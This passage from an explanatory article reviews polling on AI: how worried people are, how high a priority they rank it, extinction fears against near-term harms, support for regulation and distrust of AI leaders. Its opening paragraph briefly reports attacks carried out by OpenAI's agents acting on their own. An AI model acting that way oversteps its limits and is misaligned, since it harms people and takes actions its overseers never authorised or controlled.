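Among the rival explanations, reported incidents are the hardest to separate from the warnings, because Amodei cited the attacks by OpenAI's agents when he called for a slower pace in September 2026. Even a few weeks after those much-publicised attacks, in which the agents acted on their own, 52 per cent of Americans told Quinnipiac they worried more about humans using AI to do harm, while 33 per cent worried more about AI agents acting on their own.

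### Worry, priority and regulation

Public opinion on AI looks alarmed or indifferent depending on whether pollsters ask how worried people are or how high a priority it is for them. In a July 2023 YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, a campaign group, some 70 per cent of US voters agreed with the extinction statement that reducing the risk should be a global priority, but they did not have to choose it over other priorities.

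People rank AI low when asked to choose the issues most important to them. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters from around the start of June 2026. It found that 27 per cent thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6 per cent named AI as one of their two most important issues. Since 25 per cent thought extinction likely and did not choose AI, about 2 per cent did both. That is roughly what one would expect if the two answers were unrelated (27 per cent of 6 per cent is 1.6 per cent). Rounding makes this calculation very approximate, but it suggests that the voters who care most about AI do so for reasons other than extinction.

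Trippenbach and colleagues found a similar ranking in June 2025, in surveys of about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents considered AI a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment. AI does not stand out among possible causes of extinction either. In April 2023, YouGov found that at least four other causes concerned more people than AI did. When YouGov (2025) asked in August 2025 which causes were most likely, 55 per cent chose nuclear war, 34 per cent climate change and 26 per cent a pandemic.

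Near-term harm also worries more people than extinction does, even after three years of famous warnings about extinction. In YouGov's spring 2026 survey, 81 per cent were concerned about deepfakes, 81 per cent about privacy, 76 per cent about AI replacing human jobs and 65 per cent about AI reinforcing bias. Forty-five per cent were concerned about the end of the human race.

More people support regulating AI than worry about extinction or treat AI as a priority. In spring 2026, 75 per cent told YouGov that AI should be more regulated. In September, 86 per cent told Quinnipiac that companies should have to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Some 30 per cent wanted to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47 per cent wanted to slow down. In Politico's poll, 48 per cent favoured a pause and 31 per cent favoured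 continuing.

People can want AI regulated without fearing that it will cause human extinction. In Monmouth's 2023 poll, 55 per cent favoured a federal agency that would regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, four months before Altman proposed a licensing agency to the Senate. Adults under 35 were the least worried about human survival (46 per cent) but the most supportive of the agency (76 per cent). Those aged 55 and over were the most worried (61 per cent), yet just under half of all adults aged 35 and over supported the agency. Attitudes to government probably affect support more than attitudes to superintelligence do, since 70 per cent of Democrats and only 36 per cent of Republicans favoured the idea.

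Many Americans also accept the warnings without trusting the people who give them. About half of Politico's respondents thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction were sincere, and 26 per cent thought the warnings were marketing. Yet 74 per cent of Quinnipiac's respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. That distrust may be one reason people want independent safety standards.

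Opinion is less settled on who should write the rules. When YouGov asked in spring 2026 whether the federal government should block states from passing their own AI laws, 31 per cent were in favour, 40 per cent were opposed and 30 per cent were not sure.
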